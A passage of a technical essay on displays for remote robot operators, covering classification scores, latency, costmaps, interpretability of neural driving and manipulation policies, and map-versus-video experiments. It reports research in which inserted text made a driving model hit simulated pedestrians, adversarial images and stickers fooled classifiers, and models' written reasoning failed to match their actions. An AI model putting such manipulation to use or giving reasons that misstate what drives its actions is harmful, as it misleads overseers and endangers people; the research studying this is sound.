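An object detector rarely identifies an object with certainty. Autoware's message format has a field for the probability of a classification, which is a number from 0 to 1 according to Autoware's release notes. A display usually turns this into a word or a colour. An add-on for ROS's RViz tool can colour the box around an object by the object's category (ROS Index, *vision_msgs_rviz_plugins*). *Introducing a New RVIZ2 Plugin for Displaying Vision_msgs in ROS 2* (novog93, 2024) lists the default colours as orange for cars, blue for people, yellow for cyclists, purple for motorcycles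 and grey for everything else. The add-on can also display the score.

Suppose a detector gives a distant figure a 0.46 probability of being a cyclist, 0.44 of being a person on foot and 0.10 of being something else. If the display colours each box by its most probable category, the figure's box is yellow, just as it would be if the probability of a cyclist were 0.98. If the first two probabilities swap in the next frame, the box turns blue although the evidence has hardly changed. A designer might smooth the labels to stop the flicker, but that would remove the operator's only sign that the classification was uncertain. Printing the highest probability would help a little, but the operator still would not know which category came second. The second category is important because confusion between a cyclist and a parked motorcycle matters more than confusion between a car and a lorry.

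The label affects the robot's behavior when its software uses the category to predict movement. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to the agency's preliminary report, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), the software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, with varying predictions of where she would go. A display of only the current label would have been wrong at every stage, but a record of the changes would at least have shown that the classification was unstable.

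### Old data and predictive displays

Data takes time to reach the operator. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the median one-way delay between its cars and its remote assistance staff is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, covers 1.5 metres in the shorter time and 2.5 metres in the longer one. The answer then has to travel back. If it takes equally long and the person responds instantly, the distances are:

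| One-way delay | Car has moved when the picture arrives | Car has moved when the answer arrives | Pedestrian at 1.5 m/s has moved when the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 1.5 m | 3.0 m | 0.45 m |
| 250 ms | 2.5 m | 5.0 m | 0.75 m |

An operator who thinks for one second before responding adds another 10 metres at this speed, more than either connection does. The connection delays are also medians, so about half of the actual delays are longer.

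If the car has stopped, the positions of the car, the kerb and the traffic cones on the screen are still right when the answer comes back. Only other road users have moved. Advice that the cones close the left lane is still good half a second later, but "go now" may not be. Waymo's staff mostly avoid the problem of outdated advice because the car's software has newer data and can reject what they suggest.

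The robot's own data can also be slightly old. With Nav2's default settings, the planner's costmap can be a fifth of a second old, and the operator's copy can be a second old before any network delay. One of Autoware's optional detectors, which combines laser and camera data, keeps using the last image from each camera even if it is old. Parts of a single frame on the screen can therefore come from different moments.

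Delay matters most when a person is steering. *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which delays of around 300 milliseconds made control worse. A round trip over Waymo's domestic connection would take about as long. With longer delays, people tend to give a command, wait to see what it did, and then give the next one, which is safe but slow.

A predictive display tries to avoid the wait by calculating where the robot will be and drawing it there. Ricks, Nielsen and Goodrich distinguish this from a "quickened" display, which shows the predicted position without the old one. They built a quickened display. The operator's joystick sends a speed and a turning rate ten times per second. Each command carries a time stamp, and the operator's computer keeps a copy. When the robot sends back sensor data, it includes the time stamp of the last command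 it received. The computer discards the older commands, whose effects are already in the data, and calculates the effects of the remaining ones.

A robot with forward speed v and turning rate ω follows an arc of radius r = v/ω. After a time t it has turned through an angle ωt and moved as follows:

forward distance = r sin(ωt)

sideways distance = r(1 − cos(ωt))

At 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second, the robot follows an arc with a radius of one metre. After one second it has turned about 29 degrees and moved 0.48 metres forward and 0.12 metres to the side. The computer repeats this calculation for each waiting command and joins the arcs end to end. It then moves the robot's icon and the viewpoint to the final position, and shifts the last camera image to line up with the place where the robot took it.

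Ricks and colleagues tested their display with 32 people who had little experience with robots. With the new display, participants finished 17% faster on average and had one-fifth as many collisions as with a standard display. The new display also combined the camera image and the distance readings in one 3D scene, so the prediction may account for only part of the improvement.

Cardinaels and colleagues isolated the effect of prediction better. They had 24 beginners drive a simulated robot across moon-like terrain with a fixed round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds, the minimum for a signal to the Moon and back. Each person tried four displays, with a five-minute limit on each. The first showed only the delayed video. The second added a timeline of when each command would take effect. The third drew the robot's predicted path on the video, assuming that the wheels never slipped. The fourth surrounded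 that path with a shaded area showing the furthest the robot could stray, based on the simulation's own model of slipping and other disturbances.

| Display | Mean time | Mean number of pauses of at least 2.56 s | Mean mental demand (0–20) | Runs unfinished after five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video | 198.5 s | 7.8 | 13.2 | 2 of 24 |
| Video and command timeline | 204.2 s | 12.1 | 12.1 | 4 of 24 |
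| Video and predicted path | 138.3 s | 3.7 | 7.3 | 0 of 24 |
| Video, path and shaded area | 184.8 s | 6.7 | 9.3 | 2 of 24 |

Only the predicted path made people reliably faster. The shaded area lowered mental demand, but some participants found it too wide to steer by. The timeline had no measurable benefit, probably because people still had to work out where the robot would end up.

The path was an idealized line that ignored the wheel slip built into the simulation, but it still helped more than the display with more information about possible errors. It helped because it showed positions closer to the robot's actual position, even though no sensor had measured them. But the displays in both experiments predicted only the robot's own movement. If a person steps out from behind the crate, a predictive display will move the robot's icon forward on time but won't show the person until the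 next sensor data arrives.

### When the robot reads something else

A current, accurate display can still fail to explain a robot's behaviour if it shows data that the planner isn't using at that moment. Autoware's perception software sends the planner four streams: moving objects with their predicted paths, obstacle points from the laser, an occupancy grid and traffic signals. A display of labelled boxes and traffic lights leaves out the obstacle points and the occupancy grid.

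One Autoware user encountered this gap when a simulated car would not finish driving down a hill, although nothing was in front of it. The ground filter had briefly mistaken part of the slope for an obstacle. The mistake soon disappeared from the display, but the car still stopped at the bottom. Another contributor suggested that the planner was using the obstacle points directly, as well as the final output of the perception software, and that those points were introducing "ghost obstacles". A third mentioned that the project had recently switched to a planning module that used predicted objects instead of the points.

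In a similar report to Autoware, a simulated car got stuck on an uphill road. The user switched two planning modules to a more heavily filtered set of points, but worried that this might be dangerous because the original design used the less filtered points as a safety backup. The worry is reasonable, because if the object detector misses a fallen tree, the less filtered points may be the only reason the car stops. Making the planner read only what the display shows would remove that protection, so it would be better to display the less filtered points as well.

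Nav2's *Collision Monitor* describes a comparable backup, a program that checks sensor data directly for possible collisions, "bypassing the costmap and trajectory planners", and can intervene like an emergency stop. When the program stops the robot, the operator may see an empty aisle on the costmap, a clear path ahead and a robot that isn't moving. The costmap and the path may both be accurate, but neither shows the reason for the stop. An operator who doesn't know about the monitor would probably blame the planner.

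### When a display is good enough

Despite these departures, a top-down display can accurately show the costmap that the robot uses. Nav2's planner and controller work from the costmap, which is a table of numbers, and a display that draws it in full shows those same numbers as colours. If each number has its own colour, no information is lost in the conversion.

The program *costmap_2d_publisher.cpp*, by Marder-Eppstein and Lu, produces the copy of the costmap usually used for viewing. It compresses the ordinary costs, from 1 to 252, into a range from 1 to 98, so costs of 113 and 114 both become 44. Free space, unknown space, the obstacle itself and the zone where the robot would certainly touch it each keep a separate value. The program also publishes an exact copy of the costmap for other software to use.

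A costmap is a poor guide to what the laser measured, because the software has flattened the measurements, widened the obstacles and perhaps added a keep-out zone. Saying that a display doesn't reflect perception can mean that it doesn't match the sensor readings or that it doesn't match the planner's input, and only the first is true of a costmap. The planner's input matters more for predicting what the robot will do. A display is *faithful* to the extent that its content matches the information that determines the robot's action, and few operators need a perfect match.

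A more practical criterion is that a display is adequate for a given decision if it preserves the differences that would change the robot's action. Let D(s) be the picture the operator gets when the robot's data is in state s, and let A(s) be what the robot then does, described only as finely as the decision requires. The display is adequate if, for any two possible states s₁ and s₂:

D(s₁) = D(s₂) implies A(s₁) = A(s₂)

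For a display to be adequate for predicting what a robot will do, two situations that look the same on the screen must lead to the same action. Suppose one route around the crate crosses 20 cells with a cost of 113 each, and the other crosses 20 cells with a cost of 114 each. A planner that adds up the costs gets 2,260 and 2,280 and picks the first route. On the squeezed costmap, both cell values become 44, so both routes total 880. The display is therefore inadequate for predicting which side of the crate the robot will pass, though it is adequate for seeing where the planner would predict a collision, because the squeezing leaves the collision values distinct.

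The same detail can matter for one robot and not for another. If a warehouse robot plans only from its costmap, its display could omit a crate's label without making the route harder to predict. If a car uses labels to predict where people will go, its operator may need to see the second most likely label too. This gives some support to Ricks and colleagues, who argued for showing operators essential information in an intuitive form instead of everything available. Checking whether a detail helps operators predict the robot's behavior helps to identify what is essential.

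It sets only a minimum, though. A display can meet it and still mislead by showing differences that don't affect the robot's planning. For example, a stored map might show a grey patch of unknown space behind the crate. With Nav2's default settings, the planner treats unknown space as free, but many operators would expect the robot to avoid the patch or slow down.

The criterion also concerns what the robot will do, which may differ from what it should do. If a self-driving car's software has filtered out the brick, a screen showing an empty road correctly indicates that the car will drive on. But an operator deciding whether to stop the car needs a camera picture or other evidence that the planner doesn't have. In remote driving, the person's steering determines what the vehicle does, so the display must show the brick, and the filtered picture fails the criterion.

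Engineers can check a costmap display directly by changing the value of one cell, running the planner again and seeing whether the route changes while the display stays the same. This works because a costmap consists of separate values with known meanings. A neural network that drives without an explicit map may not have such values.

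## When a neural network drives the robot

An end-to-end policy is a neural network that takes in camera images, often along with the robot's speed or joint positions, and outputs an action or a path. It computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, which, unlike the cells of a costmap, have no assigned meaning. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles recorded driving or demonstrations of a task. When the robot steers around a crate, some activations must differ from what they would be without the crate, but there may be no single activation that means "crate, two metres ahead".

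A display can still show the network's input images and the path it outputs. To show anything in between, designers can train an extra output that draws the scene, colour the parts of the image that the network relies on most, print the reasons that some networks generate before they act, or train small classifiers, called probes, on the activations. An operator can read any of these at a glance, but it is much harder to find out whether they are related to the robot's next movement.

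### Top-down grids and decoded scenes

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) gives UniAD and VAD as examples of driving networks that compute in a top-down grid. Such a network extracts features from each camera image and places them on a ground plan around the car. A costmap cell holds one number, but a cell in a learned grid holds a list of numbers, called a vector. A grid of 200 by 200 cells with 256 numbers in each would contain about ten million numbers, and none would have a label such as "lorry" or "kerb".

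A decoder, usually a small additional network, turns these vectors into something an operator can recognise, such as boxes, lane lines or the probability that a cell is occupied. Engineers train it on scenes in which people have marked the vehicles and lanes. The part of the network that plans the path typically learns from other examples, such as recordings of where human drivers went. Both parts can take the same grid as input, but they need not use the same numbers in it.

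An imaginary cell with only two numbers, x and y, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the decoder gives the cell a vehicle score of 2x − 1, converts the score to a probability as an occupancy grid does, and draws a box if the probability is above 0.5. Suppose also that the planner brakes harder as x + 2y increases.

| Cell contents (x, y) | Probability of a vehicle | On the screen | Braking score |
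|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.95 | Vehicle | 2 |
| (2, −1) | 0.95 | Vehicle | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | Empty road | 2 |

With (2, −1), the operator's display shows a vehicle, but the car does not brake for it. With (0, 1), the display shows an empty road, but the car brakes. The decoder may be right about the road in both cases, but it ignores y, which the planner uses. Some designs reduce the gap by passing the decoder's results to the planner, though the planner may also have other inputs.

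A planner can depend very little on the scene. Song and colleagues trained driving agents built on models that handle both images and text. The full agent received camera images and a written summary of the car's speed, recent positions and route, and it wrote out its reasoning. It scored 92.38 out of 100 in simulated driving, while an agent trained without images or reasoning scored 92.54. The full agent still scored 92.27 when given images of a contradictory scene, but an agent trained without the written summary scored only 79.19. A decoder attached to the full agent could therefore draw every pedestrian correctly, and an operator would learn almost nothing from the drawing about why the car took its path. The test was lenient, since the other road users did not react to the car and it looked at most three seconds ahead, a span over which carrying on as before is often good driving.

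Decoders can also be wrong about the world while giving a very high probability. The synthetic images that Brooks uses as examples of robot illusions came from Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, who generated them to fool a classifier. They started with random equations that each drew a pattern, and kept any that raised the score for a label such as "guitar", even slightly. They then combined parts of two successful equations into new ones, and repeated the process for hundreds or thousands of generations. The classifier labelled some of the resulting images with more than 99.6% confidence. In other images, such as a pattern classified as a school bus, people can just about see what triggered the label.

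Those images took vast amounts of computing to find, and a robot would be unlikely to meet one by chance. But researchers have since changed classifiers' answers in ordinary scenes, both by altering photographs too slightly for a person to notice and by putting a few stickers on a real road sign. Training on altered images makes networks harder to fool but has not solved the problem. An operator who sees "99%" next to a box should therefore read it as the network's score for that label, which can be high even when the object isn't there.

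### Attention maps

Many robot policies are transformers, networks that divide their input into tokens, such as patches of an image or parts of words. In each layer, the network updates a token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights set how much comes from each. A display can colour each image patch by the weight it receives while the network computes the action. A saliency map looks similar, but some versions show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

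Song and colleagues added up the attention weights in one of their driving agents, separately for the time when it was writing its reasoning and the time when it was producing the path. These are the shares in the final layer, with the remainder going to other text:

| Where the attention went | While writing the reasoning | While producing the path |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 11.5% | 1.8% |
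| Summary of speed, recent positions and route | 10.4% | 27.0% |
| The reasoning it had written | – | 19.4% |

An operator would need to know which of the two columns a map came from, because a map made during the writing would show the road being used much more than it was during the planning.

The low share for images fits the finding that swapping the pictures made little difference. The reasoning, however, received a fifth of the attention but seems to have had far less than a fifth of the influence. When the researchers replaced the driving decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, the score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. The comparison is imperfect, because the attention figures came from a version of the agent with further training, and an average score can hide changes in individual paths.

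One reason is that a weight shows how much of a token's information enters the mix, but not how strong that information is or whether later layers use it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) accounted for strength by multiplying each weight by the information it carried and measuring the size of the result. They studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls robot arms. By this measure, the words of the instruction supplied 26 to 28% of the input to the action on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, but 9.7% on real robots.

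Jiang and colleagues also give an example where an attention map would have been useful. They changed an instruction to ask for the barbecue sauce instead of the tomato sauce, without changing the scene. The attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce. They note that this doesn't show the attention caused the mistake. To show that, someone would have to move the attention and see whether the arm followed.

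### Written reasoning

Some policies write a sentence or more before they act, and an operator's screen could show this text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, for example, typically write that the car is swerving slightly to one side of the lane because a truck is stopped on the other. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how these models work. A language model takes in the camera images, the car's recent motion and a prompt, then writes the reason. A separate network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into a path. Each of its layers can use the language model's internal record of the images, motion, prompt and reason. The path can therefore depend on the written reason, but it can also come directly from the images and motion.

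According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's developers wanted to tie the model's stated reasons to its actions. They linked each reason in the training data to an explicit driving decision and allowed only causes that the car could have observed by the time of that decision. In other datasets, they had found some reasons that only described the scene and some that cited events that had not happened yet.

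The text can match the path even if the path doesn't depend on the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which people can judge by comparing the text with the action, from mechanistic faithfulness, which can only be tested with an intervention. The obvious intervention is to replace the text, keep the images the same and see whether the path changes.

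Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. They measured the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. Any change of wording might change a network's output slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. Separately, they checked which side the path ended on in scenes where the unedited text included left or right.

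| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten to be wrong | Cameras blanked | Stated side matched the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few scenes |

AutoVLA's text predicted its turns well, but putting a wrong decision in the text moved the path less than removing the text. The text and path may match because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of its text moved the path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras, but the side it stated was correct less than half the time.

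The left-right check is probably too harsh on the Alpamayo models. A car that nudges left around a truck on a road that bends right can easily end up to the right of where it started, and the check would count this as a contradiction. A better check would measure the swerve relative to the lane. Still, an operator who read "nudge left" and looked at the end of the drawn path would often have been confused.

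Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove an object that the text had given as a reason, such as a parked vehicle. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the text depends on the scene. However, the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Uber, found that ORION's text agreed with its changes of speed 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The team then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The inserted text shortened the predicted path at 82% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling its words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. The text was therefore influencing the path through something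 other than its meaning.

Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. With text describing a car ahead when the road was empty, the model travelled 20.1 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. The team then put obstacles in the simulation. Without inserted text, the model stopped every time. With text stating that the road was clear and the model should accelerate, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three out of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane.

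Those figures are upper limits, because Alpamayo learned from real video and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that driving models given contradictory reasons for braking, turning and accelerating produced nearly identical paths, as long as they had either images or the car's motion history. The findings are compatible if text matters more when the other inputs give a weaker signal. That would be a drawback in a safety aid, because a mistaken sentence would affect the car's path more in fog or an unusual scene. Nguyen and colleagues point out that text that influences the path explains it better, but also allows errors in the text to affect braking.

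### Probes

A probe tests whether some particular fact is available in a network's activations. Researchers run the robot many times, record the activations and label each moment with the fact, for instance the distance to a cup. They then fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z values are activations, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. The formula is deliberately simple, because a weighted sum can recover the distance only if the policy has already done most of the computation. A large network might instead compute the distance from raw image data.

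Probes can also show where in a network a fact appears. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover the position of a robot's gripper from the first layer onwards. The position of the target object appeared only between layers 12 and 21, and in the action expert only from layer 18. Different parts of one policy can also have different information about the same joint. After a full turn of the wrist, the camera images and the activations in the vision-language part were the same as at the start. The action expert's activations differed, apparently because only it received the raw joint angle, which did not reset after a full turn.

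The most practical use so far is as an alarm. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a probe on successful runs of π0.5 to estimate the fraction of the task still to go, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Their monitor compares this with the fraction that would remain in a run of average length:

alarm score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here, t is the time since the start and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 0.40 of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates that 0.75 remains, the score is 0.35, meaning the robot is well behind schedule. The monitor raises the alarm if the score passes a set threshold.

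The monitor's reported AUROC is 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 0.5. The monitor needs very little computing because the policy has to produce the activations anyway. But it measures lateness, so a robot that correctly waits for someone to move their hand could trigger it, and it might miss a robot that confidently finishes the wrong task.

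*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from both failed and successful runs. On simulated tasks it had not trained on, its better version averaged 0.78. It sets its threshold using a separate group of successful runs, so it should raise false alarms in no more than a chosen share of successes if new runs resemble that group. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed runs. It checks how far the activations are from those in the training data and whether the robot's successive plans agree. These detectors could help an operator choose which of twenty robots to look at, but they give only one number, so the operator still has to find out what went wrong.

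### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe that works well shows that information is present in the network. The policy may still not use it. Jiang and colleagues found a striking case of this when they asked robots for a different object in a familiar scene. Probes recovered the newly requested object from the activations almost perfectly, but the robots mostly went for the old one:

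| Policy and setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the old object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

A screen displaying the probe's answer would have shown "target: barbecue sauce" while the arm reached for the tomato sauce. In training, each scene nearly always came with the same task, so the policies could do well without relying on the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result. Probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

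*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports that robot policies tended to succeed more often on instructions whose target a probe could identify more accurately, but notes that this does not establish causation. A clearer scene, for example, might make it easier both to identify the target with a probe and for the robot to complete the task.

To test whether a robot's action depends on information in its network, researchers need to change the activations that carry that information, keep everything else the same and see whether the action changes. They also need to try a random change of the same size for comparison, because a large enough disturbance anywhere in the network will alter what the robot does.

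Grant and colleagues used a drastic version of this test. They recorded activations while a policy did one task, then inserted them while it was running on a different scene with a different instruction. With π0.5, the arm followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time over 1,968 simulated episodes. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a real arm running π0.5, the inserted activations made the robot do the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The robot never did the recorded task without inserted activations, and did it once in 48 trials with random activations of the same size.

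The researchers then moved the object from the recorded task 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed there, even when the spot was empty. They conclude that the activations represent fixed positions in the workspace rather than an idea such as "pick up the toy".

This is strong evidence that these activations control the arm, but weaker evidence that the policy ignores what it sees. The team overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert, which left almost no later computation that could use the current image to correct the movement. Without this change, the policy moved the arm to the object's new position. The network seems to work out a position from the image first and settle on it in the late layers. That would make those layers a promising place for a display to read where the arm is about to go.

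Smaller edits are less dependable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues identified internal directions for properties such as speed and used them to influence a robot's behaviour. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), switching off features linked to events in a task moved the robot's path 5.37 centimetres more than switching off random features. But strengthening one feature while the robot was following an unrelated instruction did not make it lift a bowl any higher than strengthening random features did. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes the effects of such edits in earlier work as often inconsistent, weak or off target.

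An edit can also change a robot's written plan without changing which arm it uses. G0.5, a policy for a two-armed robot, writes a short plan, such as reaching for a door handle with the right gripper, and then produces the movement with the same network. In *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) used a method that reads from the activations which word the model is about to write. When they edited what this method reads, the plan switched sides in 88% of the cases where it named a side. Of 35 reaches, the edit stopped some but redirected none to the other arm.

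The movement depended mostly on a running memory that the network updates as it reads its input. When the researchers forced the plan and the choice of arm to the other side, the other arm reached in only 9% of cases. When they also added the memory from an instruction that named the other hand, it reached in 60%. The sample is small, and the researchers decoded the movements without running them on a robot. But G0.5 should have been a favourable case for monitoring, because it has no separate action expert, and a monitor that read its next words would still have named the wrong arm.

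A model can pass the causal test even when the effect doesn't depend on what it sees. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that answers questions about pictures. A probe of the activations correctly identified whether one thing was above or below another 94% of the time, but the model's own answers were not much better than chance. Strengthening the relevant activations improved the answers, but the improvement was just as large when the picture was a blank grey rectangle, so it did not show that the model was using what it saw. To show that a robot acts on an object in front of it, researchers therefore have to change the scene as well as the activations.

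An operator can't run tests like these while a robot is working, so the people who build the display have to run them beforehand and repeat them after retraining. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share a basic design, but the later model had extra training meant to make its text and actions consistent. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text had an effect three to five times weaker on R1 than on 1.5, so an operator would have needed to interpret the same displayed sentence differently after the update.

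## What experiments show about maps, cameras and views from above

An operator can misread even a faithful display. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested this by having people use different displays to drive robots through mazes, search for mannequins or judge traffic. No single view has been best for every task. Much of the early work began with the weaknesses of the camera picture.

### The keyhole effect

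Many remote robots send their operators only the picture from a forward-facing camera. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, compare using such a robot to looking through a soda straw or a keyhole. The operator sees a narrow part of the scene ahead and nothing beside or behind the robot. *Human-Robot Interaction*, a short NASA paper by Sándor, Cross and Chang, calls this the keyhole effect and says it causes poor situation awareness, which can lead to more collisions, missed features and slower driving.

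In three studies of search-and-rescue robots, operators had trouble navigating because they couldn't tell where the robot was or which way it was looking. The studies, cited by Bruemmer, Few and colleagues in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (2005), covered the robots that searched the World Trade Center in September 2001, a training exercise and a 2002 robot rescue competition. *LASSOing HRI*, by Drury, Keyes and Yanco, cites another study, in which operators on an urgent search spent an average of 30% of their time solely on getting or regaining awareness of the robot's situation.

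Bruemmer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Idaho National Laboratory, give the example of a robot approaching a doorway. The door frame leaves the camera picture well before the robot reaches it, so the operator is already looking at the next room and may think the robot is through. The robot's range sensors still detect the frame, and the robot stops to avoid hitting it, even though the operator sees a clear room ahead.

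As with Nav2's collision monitor, the picture is accurate but doesn't show the reason for the stop. The Idaho interface did mark a blockage with red ovals beside a drawing of the robot's wheels, but operators sometimes overlooked them, so the laboratory added a joystick that vibrated when they kept pushing it in a blocked direction.

Sándor and colleagues list several ways to widen the operator's keyhole view, such as adding cameras, keeping part of the robot's body in the picture, or placing a camera elsewhere in the room. The Idaho team tried removing the video.

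### A map in place of the video

In the Idaho team's second experiment, 64 visitors to the St. Louis Science Center, mostly high-school students, each had three minutes to explore a maze of artificial rocks, trees and plywood several storeys below them. The robot built a map as it went, and everyone could see a small flat version of it. Half also had live video, while the others had a 3D map covering the video window.

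The software made the 3D map by raising walls from the flat map, so the wall heights were not measured. All participants steered with the joystick, while the robot slowed and stopped by itself to avoid collisions.

| Average per participant | Video | 3D map |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick movements | 1,229 | 1,058 |
| Joystick vibrations | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Feeling of control (1–10) | 7.06 | 7.22 |

The two groups explored about the same share of the maze. The people with the 3D map moved the joystick less, which the researchers used as a sign of lower workload, and pushed towards blocked directions less often. The difference in how much control people felt they had is too small to mean much. The video alone needed three million bits per second, while the whole interface with the 3D map needed 64,000, about 2% as much. Bruemmer and colleagues point out that the lower data rate would let people operate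 robots in bunkers, caves and collapsed buildings, where a video signal often can't get through.

Each vibration marks a moment when the robot had detected an obstacle and the operator was still pushing towards it. The researchers took fewer vibrations as a sign that people better understood why the robot was intervening. This measure is indirect, since an impatient person might understand the reason and push anyway.

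The task also favoured the map, because the researchers scored people on how much of the maze they had mapped and did not require them to recognise objects. An operator could not tell from laser readings alone whether a shape in the maze was a mannequin or a rock, and Bruemmer and colleagues expected the best interface to balance video with the map.

### The camera picture inside the map

With Goodrich and Ricks, Nielsen (who also worked on the Idaho experiments) tested a display that combines the map and the video. It shows a 3D scene from above and behind the robot. The map lies on the floor of the scene with its walls raised, a model of the robot stands in the right place, and the video appears on a panel in front of the model. If the camera turns left, the panel swings to the left of the model. They compared this with a conventional display that shows the video and a flat map in separate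 windows.

The first of their six experiments tested the display that drew the robot at its predicted position. Besides the 32 people who used a simulator, eight drove a real robot, which was more than 700 metres away, through a laboratory full of cardboard boxes. They took an average of 270 seconds and had 6 collisions with the combined display, compared with 553 seconds and 83 collisions with the conventional one.

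Three of the later experiments covered exploring and searching, using simulated robots:

| Task | Participants | Separate windows | Combined display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a room with obstacles | 30 per display | 272 s, 14.9 collisions | 178 s, 5.1 collisions |
| Looking for flags, fixed camera | 44 per display | 249 s, 11.1 collisions | 181 s, 4.1 collisions |
| Looking for flags, movable camera | 44 per display | 250 s, 6.0 collisions | 157 s, 0.6 collisions |
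| Searching a cave for six minutes | 18, using both | 18.1 places identified, 8.6 collisions | 21.1 places identified, 4.8 collisions |

In the first of these tasks, 17 of the 30 people with separate windows never finished, compared with 9 of the 30 with the combined display. Many had driven the robot into a wall and couldn't get it out. The figures in the table exclude people who didn't finish, so they probably understate the difference.

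A movable camera let people look down side corridors without driving into them. With separate windows, they typically stopped at each junction, turned the camera to look, and centred it again before driving on, which saved no time overall. With the combined display, they generally kept driving while they looked.

Nielsen and colleagues also tested what the map and the video each contributed by having people drive through mazes with only the map, only the video, or both. Twenty-four people did this in a simulator and 21 with a real robot in the corridors of a university building. In the simulator, when the map and video were in separate windows, people were fastest with the map alone, and adding the video slowed them down. With the real robot, people were much slower with the flat map alone than with the video alone, and having both was no faster than the video alone.

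One possible reason for this reversal is that the simulator gave its mapping program perfect information, while the real robot had to build its map from laser readings. The real robot, unlike the simulated one, also prevented collisions by itself.

With the combined display, adding video did not worsen performance in the simulator, and on the real robot the map and video together gave the best result. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separate windows divide the operator's attention, while a single scene lets the operator use each source to interpret the other.

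Separate map and video windows are hard to use because the operator has to rotate each picture mentally before giving a command. North is always at the top of the conventional map, so when the robot faces south, pushing the joystick forward moves its icon down the screen. If the camera is pointing sideways, driving forward makes the video slide sideways. In the combined display, driving forward always moves the robot further into the scene.

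The combined display was still faster than separate windows when a delay was added. Eighteen people drove the simulated mazes with 0, 0.5 and 1 second of added delay, without any predictive display, and were 27%, 26% and 19% faster, respectively, with the combined display. With half a second of added delay, they took about as long using the combined display as they did using the separate windows with no added delay.

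These results are strong, but the designers were testing their own display against their own version of the conventional one. In the search with a real robot, the combined display made no significant difference to the total time or the number of objects found, although people identified each object about 10% faster. All the test areas were flat, and the laser scanned only a few inches above the floor. The experiments also don't support a view from directly above, since the flat map was part of the display that did worse.

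### Rescue workers and two interfaces

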